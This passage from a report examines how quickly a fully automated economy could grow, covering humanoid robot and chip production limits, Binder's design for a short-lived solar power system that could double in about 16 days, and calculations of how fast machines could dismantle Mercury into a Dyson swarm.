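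The limit could rise quickly, because reducers must be made to micrometre accuracy but don't need clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Existing plans might quadruple output by 2030, and a surge in demand might multiply it by 10 to 30. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, but usually two years or more in the West. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

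Denain and Rivière also looked at past emergencies. American production of fighter planes grew by 25 percent a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber took four years to become a large industry, even with government money and wartime urgency. If robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

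This is compatible with Binder's transition, in which the robot population passes 20 million about four years after full automation. Denain and Rivière assume human managers and workers run the factories, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots. Their figures show how long the start could take, but they do not set a limit on how fast a mature robot economy could double.

### Chips and tasks that resist automation

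Some researchers think advanced chips would limit growth more than robots would. Chip plants take years to build and need very complex equipment, so doubling their output every year might be impossible at any price. Binder replies that chip-making uses only a small share of the economy's equipment, and that building more plants can make up for long delays. He concedes that his tables could hide the problem, because they give equipment levels for only about 70 broad groups of industries. He assigned each group's average to every industry in it, so the chip plants in his calculations need no more equipment per dollar of output than an average electronics factory.

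Under his treatment of delays, a three-year delay at a growth rate of 0.6 per year in effect makes a plant about six times as expensive (exp(0.6 × 3) ≈ 6). The economy could still double in 18 months if all robots and computing cost ten times as much, so this rough check suggests that slow chip plants should not greatly reduce its long-run growth rate. They could slow growth more at the start, when each additional chip would have to wait for a plant that nobody had begun to build.

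Another objection is that machines may never be able to do some tasks. Binder replies that the people whose jobs disappeared could do those tasks instead. If one task in 20 still needed a person, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. That is just over four doublings, during which AI might learn the remaining tasks. This works only if former drivers and clerks could learn to do whatever machines could not.

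The economists Jones and Tonetti expect such "weak links" to matter for decades. In their model, automation makes growth accelerate over the next 75 years, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than without the acceleration. They roughly estimate that industry has historically automated about 2 percent of its remaining tasks each year. At that rate, it would take nearly 150 years to automate 95 percent of today's unautomated tasks. Binder's forecast starts when machines can already do all or nearly all of these tasks. The two forecasts differ mainly on when machines will reach that point, and the input-output tables contain no evidence about the timing.

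The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* draws a similar conclusion from history, arguing that growth much faster than 3 percent a year should seem implausible because rich countries find even that rate hard to sustain. Binder replies that those countries needed new ideas to grow because they could not manufacture workers. His explanation fits standard growth theory but has not yet been tested in any economy.

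### Regulation, demand and likelihood

Governments might also forbid rapid growth. Binder expects regulation to slow it but not to stop it everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't. This argument is weaker before the robot economy matures, while a few countries make most of the chips and reducers and could restrict their sale. Rules can also slow growth without banning it, since a two-year wait for a building permit delays a factory as much as two extra years of construction.

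Demand could limit growth if hardly anyone had a job and so few people could buy the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production. If governments distributed the goods, ordinary consumption could therefore absorb between three and four doublings of production. Growth beyond that would require people to want new kinds of goods, or governments and companies to want more machines for their own purposes. An arms race would create demand for more machines, since military power depends heavily on industrial output.

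Binder's estimate starts by assuming full automation. A commenter who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, fairly noted that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder writes that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only if full automation does not happen. In 2025, people bought humanoid robots mostly for research or marketing, because few of the robots could do useful work.

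## A solar power system designed to copy itself quickly

Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an automated economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. In part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he works out how much faster energy supply could grow if engineers designed the equipment to be copied quickly rather than to last. His solar power system would last only a year, but it could double in as little as 16 days.

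### Energy payback time

A power system's growth rate λ cannot exceed 1/T, where T is its energy payback time, the time it takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. A population of such panels therefore needs at least about seven days to double, even if labour, land and machinery impose no further limit.

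Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. They take several times longer to earn back their price, most of which is labour and equipment.

Binder also calculated payback times from the American input-output tables. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. He assumed that robots do all the work, plants run day and night, and nobody builds anything just to accommodate human workers.

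| Industry | Payback with present energy sources | Payback if everything runs on present-day solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

This economy could double in about seven months with present energy sources, but would need 17 months with solar power. The payback time of the solar power stations alone would keep the doubling time from falling below 13 months. Faster-copying power stations would therefore help a solar economy more than any other improvement.

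### The thermodynamic minimum for materials

The energy needed to build a power system is the total, across all its materials, of each material's mass multiplied by the energy needed to make a kilogram of it. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy per kilogram. Iron ore, for example, is mainly iron bound to oxygen. Separating the two takes at least the Gibbs free energy of the reaction, which is the energy a perfectly reversible process would use. For the common ore hematite, this is 742 kilojoules for every 112 grams of iron, or 6.6 megajoules per kilogram. Aluminium binds oxygen more tightly and needs at least 29 megajoules per kilogram.

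Binder's design allows 13 megajoules per kilogram for steel and 76 for aluminium. The best plants use up to about twice the minimum energy, and this has barely improved in decades. Getting closer to the minimum would take more heat exchangers and better-controlled furnaces, which a self-copying system would also have to copy. Published figures often overstate the gap because they count the fuel burned to generate electricity rather than the electricity itself.

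For some materials the minimum energy is close to zero or negative. Copper usually comes from ores that contain sulphur, and turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. Copper still needs about 37 megajoules per kilogram, including the energy to crush the ore. Titanium also takes far more energy than its minimum, and every attempt to replace the standard process has failed.

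Most materials take roughly the same energy per kilogram to produce, within about a factor of ten, whereas the layers of a solar panel differ in thickness by a factor of a thousand. Binder therefore looked for ways to reduce mass.

### A panel made of plastic film

Most of an ordinary solar panel's mass is there to help it survive decades outdoors. In a system that doubles within weeks, a panel produces many times the energy used to make it long before it is a year old, so Binder designed every component to last one year. He developed the design with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7.

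The panel is a plastic film about 85 micrometres thick, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light, and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, which is enough to absorb about 99 percent of the light it can use.

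| Part of the panel | Mass (grams per square metre) | Energy to make it (megajoules per square metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic sheets and filling | 68 | 1.90 |
| Aluminium oxide moisture barriers | 6 | 1.20 |
| Perovskite layers | 5 | 0.29 |
| Steel staples | 11 | 0.14 |
| Electrical contacts and hard coatings | 10 | 0.23 |
| Forming and laminating the film | – | 0.32 |
| Total | 100 | 4.08 |

At a sunny site, a square metre of ground receives about 200 watts, averaged over day and night. The panel converts 25 percent of this into electricity, and dust, heat and resistance in the wiring leave 80 percent of the result. Its average output is therefore

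200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre.

At 40 watts, the panel produces 4.08 megajoules in about 28 hours. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to make, the panel would need about nine hours to produce the energy used to build it.

An efficiency of 25 percent is optimistic. The best cells of this type have reached 28 percent in the laboratory, and Binder expects complete panels to reach 22 to 25 percent. At 22 percent, the payback time would be 32 hours.

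### Adding storage and a power line

A panel takes 28 hours to generate as much energy as was used to make it, but the system also needs copper cables to collect the current from each hectare and a converter to raise the voltage. The cables and converter together take about half as much energy to make as the panels. A converter built today would use silicon carbide switches, but the crystals grow too slowly for a system that has to double in weeks. Binder chose ordinary silicon, although it makes the converter's iron core 2.7 times heavier.

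If the factories are 1,000 kilometres away, the power line takes more energy to build than the panels and batteries combined. Suppose a line of length L delivers power P through two wires, one at a voltage V above the ground's and the other at V below it. It loses the fraction

ρLP/(2AV²)

of its power as heat, where ρ is the resistivity of the metal and A the cross-section of each wire. Doubling the voltage cuts the metal needed to a quarter, but it also requires taller towers to keep the wires away from the ground. Binder found that the total energy cost is lowest at about 500,000 volts. At that voltage, each kilometre of line needs 2.9 grams of aluminium and 13 grams of steel towers for every kilowatt it carries. The line loses about a tenth of its power over 1,000 kilometres.

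The system stores energy for the night in iron-air batteries. Charging turns iron ore into metallic iron, which rusts again as the battery discharges. The ore costs almost nothing, but a battery that can deliver one megajoule takes 3.8 megajoules to build. The largest part of this energy goes into the first charge, which has to remove more oxygen than later charges do. The batteries return only 55 percent of the energy put into them. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 percent but need about ten times as much material.

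The solar estimate in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* included only four hours of battery storage. The batteries in the part 4 design can supply the average load for about 12 hours. That is enough for a night, but a week of cloud would still stop the factories.

Each part of the complete system adds to its payback time:

| Part | Payback time added (days) |
|---|---|
| Panels, including extra ones to cover losses | 1.8 |
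| Cables, converters and 1,000 km of line | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.4 |

The system weighs about 50 kilograms per kilowatt, more than half of it batteries. It therefore produces 20 watts per kilogram and has a conversion energy of about 18 megajoules per kilogram.

If producing each material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4. No real system could reach 3.4 days, because that figure is based on copper taking no energy to produce.

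Leaving out the batteries would raise the payback time at this distance to 12.3 days. The line would carry nothing at night and a large current at noon, and because losses rise with the square of the current, it would need about two and a half times as much aluminium. Without a long line, a system with no batteries has a payback time of 1.7 days.

### Supply delays

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in 7.2 days if new equipment started work as soon as factories spent the energy to make it. In practice, metal has to cool, plastic has to cure, and a field of panels finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. If a fraction f(τ) of the energy is spent a time τ before the equipment starts work, the growth rate obeys

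λT · Σ f(τ) exp(λτ) = 1.

Early spending counts for more because the system was smaller then.

Binder estimated how long each step takes if all the factories stand side by side. Refining copper and nickel by electrolysis is the slowest step, at about a week, but those metals account for only about 4 percent of the energy. Two-thirds of the energy is used only a day or two before the equipment starts work. The average delay is 2.4 days, which raises the shortest doubling time from 7.2 days to 8.7.

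Materials are transported in two or three stages from the mine to the solar field, and losing a few days at each stage would cause a much longer delay than all the processing. Binder expects automation to reduce most of these waits to less than a day.

### The energy in the factories

The system also needs smelters, rolling mills and trucks, which take energy to build. In a slowly growing economy, this adds little to the energy used per unit of output because each factory produces for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, it adds much more because most factories are only a few weeks old and have made very little.

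Suppose a product takes a megajoules to make directly, on a machine that took E megajoules to build and makes n units a day. If the machines multiply at a rate λ, their average age is 1/λ. Spreading the energy in each machine over the output of that average age gives a total energy per unit of

a + λE/n = a(1 + λb), where b = E/(na).

Binder calls b the breakeven time, which is how long the machine must run before the energy put directly into its products equals the energy used to build it.

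An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes about 2.6 million megajoules to build. It makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, which takes 62 million megajoules, so its breakeven time is 16 days. Building the cell adds 0.1 percent to the energy needed to make the metal in an economy that grows 2.3 percent a year, and 83 percent in one that doubles every 13 days.

Binder made the same estimate for all 36 processes that the solar system needs. Adding them up gives a payback time that depends on the growth rate,

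T = T₀ + λK,

where T₀ is the 10.4 days calculated without factories. K is the sum, over all the processes, of each one's share of those days multiplied by its breakeven time, and it comes to 154 days squared. The growth rate cannot exceed 1/T, so at its maximum

Kλ² + T₀λ = 1.

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, so the system doubles every 13 days. At that rate, the factories add 8.3 days to the payback time.

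| Process | Direct energy (days of payback) | Breakeven time (days) | Days added by its factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 3.0 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.4 | 78 | 1.5 |
| Making silicon switches | 0.1 | 151 | 0.9 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.4 | 21 | 0.4 |
| All other processes | 6.6 | 8 | 2.9 |

Factories also take time to build. Binder allowed two to three weeks for most of them and up to five for the hottest, because their brick linings crack if they warm up too fast. The table shows how each correction lengthens the shortest possible doubling time.

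| What the calculation includes | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Shortest doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic minimum for every material | 107 | 2.4 |
| Present process energies | 35 | 7.2 |
| Supply delays, with free factories | 29 | 8.7 |
| Energy in the factories, without delays | 20 | 13 |
| Energy in the factories and all delays | 16 | 16 |

The last row still leaves out the time materials spend in transit. Binder also calculated doubling times with transport delays of up to 12 days at every link, for systems with and without batteries and with and without the long line. The shortest doubling times stayed between about ten days and a month.

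### Scarce elements and land

A one-gigawatt system that doubled every 16 days would match humanity's present power use of about 20 terawatts in seven and a half months. Soon afterwards it would run short of materials. Binder puts the limit at around 100 terawatts for iodine and caesium, both used in the perovskite layers, and near 1,000 terawatts for tin. Dividing world reserves by the amounts his design needs gives somewhat lower limits.

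| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts (million tonnes) | World reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | at most 0.19 | 60 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 |

The system would therefore use up the known caesium less than a month after matching present power use. Iodine could come from seawater, and Binder thinks engineers could design cells without caesium.

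Copper could become a limit sooner than Binder suggests. He writes that this would happen only once panels covered most of the land and supplied about 6,000 terawatts. But by his own figures, even the wider category of known copper resources would run out at 1,700 terawatts, with less than a third of the land covered. Aluminium could replace some of the copper.

Without these shortages, the system could grow from 20 to 6,000 terawatts in about four and a half months, and would then run out of land. From then on, because the equipment is short-lived, factories would have to replace the whole system every year, which would take about 3 percent of its output. They would also have to recycle nearly all of its scarce elements or mine them again.

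Binder also considered other energy sources. Fossil fuels and nuclear fission could have payback times of days to weeks at the thermodynamic minimum. But fossil fuels are finite and release carbon dioxide when burned, and reactors are large and slow to build. Wind and hydroelectric power could not expand far enough.

### Weak points in the design

Nobody has built this system, and some of its components have never worked for as long as it requires. The battery catalyst that helps iron react with air would have to last a year, or 8,760 hours, but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder estimates that a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from 55 to 50 percent, which would slow growth only slightly. The thin perovskite panels would also have to survive a year of rain and sun. A shorter life would matter less during rapid growth, because only about 2 percent of the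 equipment in a system that doubles every 16 days is more than three months old. Failure after three weeks would be a much bigger problem, because about 40 percent of the panels would be older than that.

The estimates for the factories are the least certain part. Binder used another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to design the lightest plant that could carry out each process for a year and to estimate construction times. He compared the ten most important results with present-day industries. Most had breakeven times between one and six times shorter than the existing industry's, and two had longer ones. Delivery trucks had a much shorter breakeven time, 38 days instead of 732, because Binder assumed that they would run around the clock.

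Errors in these estimates have a limited effect on the doubling time, because slower growth gives each factory more time to make up for the energy used to build it. Using the present figure for trucks would lengthen the doubling time from 13 days to about 16, and doubling the energy used to build every factory would have a similar effect. When Binder replaced all the new factory designs with the equipment industry uses today, the doubling time rose to 32 days, not counting delays.

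A larger uncertainty is whether the rest of the economy could keep up. Sixteen days is the shortest doubling time this design's energy supply would allow, but other industries could make the actual time much longer. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep pace, but he made no comparable estimate for robots, vehicles or computer chips, apart from the silicon switches in the converters. These products have long supply chains, and he acknowledges they might limit growth more than energy does.

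Binder's input-output tables suggest that the rest of industry would limit growth, at least with present methods. If energy were free, the automated economy's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, which shortens its doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Today's machine-tool industry could not double in less than 20 days even if it put all its output into copying itself. Doubling the economy in weeks would therefore require new designs for most of industry, and Binder has worked out only the energy supply in detail.

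When Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's interview, he criticized Binder's analyses for providing little information about likelihood. This criticism applies especially to the solar design, because the 16-day figure requires new panels, batteries and factories that all work as planned, whereas Part 1 started from factories that already exist. The calculation does show that today's payback time of about a year results from how people build solar power stations, and that physics would allow a much shorter one.

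### Nanotechnology and energy supply

More advanced technology would not necessarily make the energy supply grow much faster. Binder points out that nanomachines would face the same limits if they stored power overnight or sent it across a country. Chemical bonds limit how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold, and the resistance of metals determines how much conductor a power line needs. He expects that such a system would still take weeks to double.

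Machines could do without transmission and storage if they used power where they collected it, and only while the sun shone. The main limit would then be the thickness of the solar panels, and Binder cannot rule out a doubling time of several days on energy grounds. In his design, the perovskite layers alone would collect as much energy as it took to make them in about two hours, close to the doubling time of the fastest cyanobacteria. The whole panel would need 28 hours, mostly because of the plastic and moisture barriers that protect those layers.

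## Taking the planet Mercury apart

A growing solar-powered economy eventually runs out of land on Earth. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times as much as reaches the Earth, so machines in space could collect far more. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilisation might use the whole output of its star. He noted that industry growing 1 percent a year would expand a trillion-fold in about 3,000 years. He suggested Jupiter as building material. Jupiter's mass would make a shell two to three metres thick around the Sun at the Earth's distance, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*.

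Most later designs replace the shell with a Dyson swarm of separate collectors, which can be light and flimsy because each one orbits on its own. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that self-copying machines could turn Mercury into such a swarm in about 31 years. The swarm would supply the power to launch probes to other galaxies.

### Gravitational binding energy

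A planet's gravitational binding energy is the least energy that can pull all its matter apart against its own gravity. Lifting one kilogram from the surface of a body of mass M and radius R, far enough that it never falls back, takes GM/R joules. As miners strip the body layer by layer, M and R both shrink and each kilogram becomes easier to lift. For a body of uniform density, the average over the whole job is three-fifths of the starting value, so the total is

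U = 3GM²/(5R).

The table shows how long the Sun's entire output would take to supply this energy. The Sun's mass is concentrated near its centre, so its binding energy is two to three times what the formula gives, and the table's figure for the Sun includes this correction. The Earth and Jupiter are also denser in the middle, but the correction for them is much smaller.

| Body | Binding energy (joules) | Per kilogram (megajoules) | Time at the Sun's full output |
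|---|---|---|---|
| Ceres, the largest asteroid | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.08 | 0.2 seconds |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 5.5 | 79 minutes |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² | 38 | 7 days |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ | 1,100 | 170 years |
| Sun | about 6 × 10⁴¹ | 300,000 | about 50 million years |

Dyson's own figure for Jupiter was 800 years, which includes the work of rearranging the material.

Mercury is an easy planet to take apart. Lifting an average kilogram of it into space takes about half the energy a bacterium needs to build a kilogram of dry cell. Mercury is also close to the Sun, so each square metre of solar collector receives more than six times as much light as it would near the Earth.

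### The loop

Armstrong and Sandberg's machines use power from collectors to mine Mercury and launch the material, and the material becomes more collectors.

1. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Panels and later collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they receive as useful power on the planet.
2. A tenth of that power launches material into space, for example with electromagnetic mass drivers. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and processing, or is lost as heat.
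3. Half of the launched material is suitable for collectors. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, half the planet's mass would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre.
4. Five years after launch, the new collectors are in the right orbits and start to beam power back to Mercury.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance from the Sun delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so a square metre of collector supplies 3,000 watts, 300 of which go into launching rock. Lifting a kilogram from Mercury's surface takes 9 megajoules at first. Each square metre of collector can therefore launch a kilogram every 8.3 hours, and launching the 7.8 kilograms of rock needed for another square metre takes 2.7 days.

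A collector thus gathers enough energy to build another in less than three days, but the delay is five years, so the delay almost entirely determines the growth rate. With p/e = 1/2.7 per day and L = 5 years, the formula λ = (p/e)·exp(−λL) gives a growth rate of 0.98 per year and a doubling time of eight and a half months. The doubling time is much shorter than the delay because each collector supplies the energy to build hundreds of others before the first of them arrives.

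Armstrong and Sandberg report that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. With their five assumptions, the delay formula gives about 35 years. It gives 31 years if the collectors copy themselves twice as fast, so a factor of two somewhere in the calculation could explain the difference.

| Delay per cycle | Doubling time | Time to take Mercury apart |
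|---|---|---|
| None | 2 days | 3 months |
| 1 month | 12 days | 20 months |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| 2 years | 4 months | 17 years |
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 35 years |
| 10 years | 15 months | 62 years |

Other changes matter less. If a hundredth of the power went into launching instead of a tenth, the job would take 59 years. A seed a hundred times larger would save less than five years.

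Armstrong and Sandberg's conclusion that the details are not very important as long as the loop works holds for the early decades, when the machines are few, but not for the end. By the end of the 35-year schedule, the launchers throw about 6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms into space every second, more than 50 times the material people now use in a year. Every square metre of Mercury's surface would have to supply over 80 kilograms per second, which would lower the ground by more than a centimetre per second. The calculation also leaves out the mass of the mining and launching machines, which would have to multiply as fast as the collectors.

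### The heat objection

A blog post, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, argues that the planet would get too hot for the launchers long before they finished. If the Sun's whole output reached Mercury and turned into heat there, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvins. The 35-year schedule needs much less power, because 99 percent of the collectors are added after the planet is gone. But even the 6 × 10²³ watts it uses at the end would keep the surface at about 19,000 kelvins if all of that power turned into heat there.

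The post assumes that lifting the planet's material leaves behind as much heat as the energy needed to lift it, which is true of launchers that are 50 percent efficient. Mercury's surface would then have to radiate heat equal to the planet's binding energy, 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. At 2,000 kelvins, roughly the melting point of Mercury's rock and iron, the surface radiates 6.8 × 10¹⁹ watts, so this would take about 840 years.

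Even that estimate is too short, because the planet's surface shrinks as it loses mass. For a body of uniform density, the radiating area and the energy needed to lift a kilogram are both proportional to the square of the radius. The two effects cancel, so the planet loses mass at a constant rate, and dismantling it takes five-thirds as long as estimated.

| Surface temperature | Time with a fixed surface (years) | Time with a shrinking surface (years) |
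|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 | 22,000 |
| 2,000 K (rock and iron melt) | 840 | 1,400 |
| 3,000 K (rock and iron boil) | 170 | 280 |
| 4,000 K (the most heat-resistant materials melt) | 53 | 88 |

The post estimates that the machines would reach the heat limit about two decades into the project and would then need anywhere from decades to thousands of years to finish. As with Freitas's nanomachines, growth would be exponential up to that point and linear afterwards.

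Refining the rock on Mercury would make the problem worse. Armstrong and Sandberg allow nine joules for processing and losses for every joule of launch energy. If all nine became heat on the planet, the times in the table would be nine times longer. The launchers would therefore have to send up raw rock to be refined in orbit, where Armstrong and Sandberg put the factory in the small-scale mining operation they describe.

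The planet's interior cannot absorb much of the heat. Warming a kilogram of rock by 1,000 degrees takes about half a megajoule, less than a tenth of the average energy needed to lift it. Heat also travels only about 25 metres through rock in a decade. Rock on its way to the launchers could carry some heat away, but this would work less well in the deeper layers, which are already hot. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the core as a concern.

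### Mirrors, beams and radiators

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic raised a different objection. Armstrong and Sandberg write that very large, light mirrors would concentrate sunlight, which the critic took to mean focusing it on Mercury. No arrangement of mirrors or lenses can make a target hotter than the light's source. If it could, heat would flow from a colder body to a hotter one without any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

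That rule is correct, but the critic's figure for the most power that mirrors could deliver, 10¹⁵ watts, is far too low. A Mercury surrounded on all sides by images of the Sun would receive 4.7 × 10²¹ watts and settle at the Sun's surface temperature of about 5,800 kelvins. This is less than a hundredth of the power required at the end of the schedule, so mirrors alone would not be enough.

Sandberg replied that the plan doesn't depend on mirrors aimed at the planet. Collectors in space would convert sunlight into electricity and could send it down as microwaves, which antennas on Mercury would turn back into electricity. He accepted that each conversion loses energy, but said the losses wouldn't be orders of magnitude. The critic answered that the second law of thermodynamics rules out concentrating power this much by any method. This is wrong, because the swarm gives off most of the sunlight's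 energy as heat in space and delivers only the rest. A solar-powered laser can heat a speck of matter far above the Sun's temperature for the same reason.

The critic then imagined a heat engine on Mercury that used the incoming power, and calculated that it would need radiators with more than a billion times the planet's surface area. That figure is also too high, because even if all 10²⁴ watts turned into heat on the planet, radiating it at 2,000 kelvins would take about 15,000 times Mercury's surface area. Even so, the exchange ended on the right question of how much heat the equipment on the ground would release. Sandberg agreed that removing waste heat is "by no means trivial" and could slow mining that is too concentrated.

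### More efficient launchers

A launcher that wasted less energy would allow a much faster schedule. In the table, the machines are assumed to multiply as before until the surface reaches 2,000 kelvins, and then to launch at the highest rate that this temperature allows.

| Heat left on Mercury per joule of launch energy | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| 1 joule | 1,400 years |
| 0.1 joules | 170 years |
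| 0.02 joules | 60 years |
| 0.001 joules | 35 years |

To keep the original schedule, the launchers and the antennas that power them could together waste only about a thousandth of the launch energy. Armstrong and Sandberg cite designs for superconducting coilguns with a theoretical efficiency close to 100 percent, but they assume 50 percent for launching their intergalactic probes. At that efficiency, taking Mercury apart would take 1,400 years. No coilgun has worked at 2,000 kelvins, and known superconductors must stay far below that temperature. Refrigeration could keep them cold, but it would add to the heat the surface has to radiate.

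The blog post suggests catching the rock in space instead. Launchers would throw it only a few hundred metres up, and a heavy cup-shaped satellite would scoop it up while sweeping past. About half the energy would still become heat, but the heat would be in the satellite, which could radiate it away far from the planet. The post leaves open how large the scoop would have to be to survive the impact at several kilometres per second.

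### Lighter collectors

Armstrong and Sandberg got 3.92 kilograms per square metre by dividing half of Mercury's mass by the area the collectors would cover, not by estimating how much material a collector needs. That much iron would make a sheet half a millimetre thick, but they expect most of each collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held in place by struts. The film alone would weigh 8 grams per square metre.

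Thinner collectors need less rock, so they release less heat on Mercury. The next table assumes that half the mined material is usable and that each joule of launch energy leaves a joule of heat behind.

| Collector | Mass (grams per square metre) | Share of Mercury mined | Shortest time at 2,000 K | Shortest time at 1,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg's average | 3,920 | 100% | 1,400 years | 22,000 years |
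| As heavy as Binder's plastic panel | 100 | 2.5% | 36 years | 570 years |
| Iron film without struts | 8 | 0.2% | 3 years | 45 years |
| Foil that sunlight can hold up | 1.5 | 0.04% | 6 months | 9 years |

The last row describes a statite, a reflector so light that the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity, so it hovers instead of orbiting. Sandberg wrote in the online discussion that he had come to prefer statites because they need orders of magnitude less material and would leave Mercury almost intact.

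Using less material per collector also speeds up growth. With the 8-gram film and the same five-year delay, all the material for the swarm could leave Mercury in about 15 years if heat were no obstacle. However, the film reflects light, and the estimate omits the mass of the equipment needed to convert that light into power.

Collectors could also orbit closer to the Sun. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) assumes a swarm at ten times the Sun's radius, which a future civilisation could use to extend the Sun's life by removing some of its material. A sphere of that size has about a seventieth of the area of one at Mercury's distance. But a sheet that absorbed all the light there and radiated from both sides would reach about 1,500 kelvins, far too hot for ordinary solar cells. The paper describes the same loop of mining and collecting on Mercury and puts the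 time needed to produce a swarm at "a matter of decades", but includes no new calculation of that time.

Machines could also build many collectors on Mercury's surface before launching anything. The planet intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. (The blog post gives 6.5 × 10¹⁵, which is too low by a factor of 26.) If the machines first multiplied on the ground until they captured all of this sunlight, the launches would take about 18 years instead of 35, ignoring heat. Covering the sunlit side would take 24 doublings of the one-square-kilometre seed, without the long wait for collectors to reach their orbits.

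### Asteroids

Asteroids avoid much of the heat problem because they are small. The energy needed to take a body apart grows as the fifth power of its radius, while its surface area grows as the square. If each joule of launch energy came with a joule of heat and the surface was at 1,000 kelvins, miners could take Ceres apart in 25 years, compared with 22,000 years for Mercury. Ceres contains enough material for a swarm of 8-gram film even if only half the material is usable. Sandberg said that with light foils he would need only the largest asteroids, and that working in many places at once would make heat easier to shed.

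But the asteroids are a worse place to collect energy. Sunlight at Ceres is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so machines there would grow more slowly unless collectors nearer the Sun beamed power to them. A complete swarm at that distance would also need 50 times the area of one at Mercury's. Even at 1.5 grams per square metre, it would weigh more than the asteroid belt, so builders would have to move the material inwards. A direct path from Ceres's orbit to one like Mercury's requires velocity changes of about 25 kilometres per second, six times the escape velocity of Mercury. Thin reflectors could make the journey using the pressure of sunlight instead of fuel, but the time this takes would lengthen each cycle.

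In the same discussion, Sandberg said his main difficulty was deciding how many of each kind of machine the system should build at each moment, rather than energy or heat. He did not know how to calculate those numbers. Binder's transition calculation solves a similar problem for 71 American industries, but nobody has compiled the equivalent tables for mining in space.

### Shubov's guided factories

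The plan for Mercury assumes that machines can do any task people can, including building more factories. In *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, Shubov (2021) thinks full automation may come only after people have settled the Solar System. He proposes a "guided" factory that makes most of its own mass from local material but relies on astronauts and imports its most complicated parts from Earth.

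On Mercury, mirrors would concentrate sunlight to heat potassium vapour to about 850 °C, and the vapour would drive engines. Turbines are the most compact choice, at 4 to 5 kilograms per kilowatt, but the colony would have to import them. Stirling engines are more efficient and easier to make locally, but weigh 18 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt. At 80 megajoules per kilogram, Shubov's figure for simple aluminium smelting, even the heaviest Stirling engine would need only 28 days to generate the energy that went into its materials, not counting mirrors and radiators.

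Mercury's surface is 5 to 10 percent aluminium and up to 3 percent graphite, which can be used to extract metals from sulphide minerals. But it contains only 0.6 to 1.7 percent iron. Most of the planet's iron is in its core, so the first collectors would have to use aluminium or magnesium. Armstrong and Sandberg also mention that early collectors might contain less iron.

Shubov compares machine tools by the time each takes to process its own mass of material. This is two days for a machine that makes steel pipe and 10 to 26 days for machines that make nuts. A piece of metal has to go through about five machines, so he estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole sequence. That would allow a short doubling time, but he claims only that a factory needs to double in less than a year to be useful. Setting up the first colony beyond the Moon would take about ten years before rapid growth began.

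| Stage | Doublings since the previous stage | Mass (tonnes) | Electric power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established colony | 10–12 | several million | 2–5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Self-sufficient space civilisation | 15–18 | 10¹² | 0.5–1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Dyson swarm of habitats | 30–33 | 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

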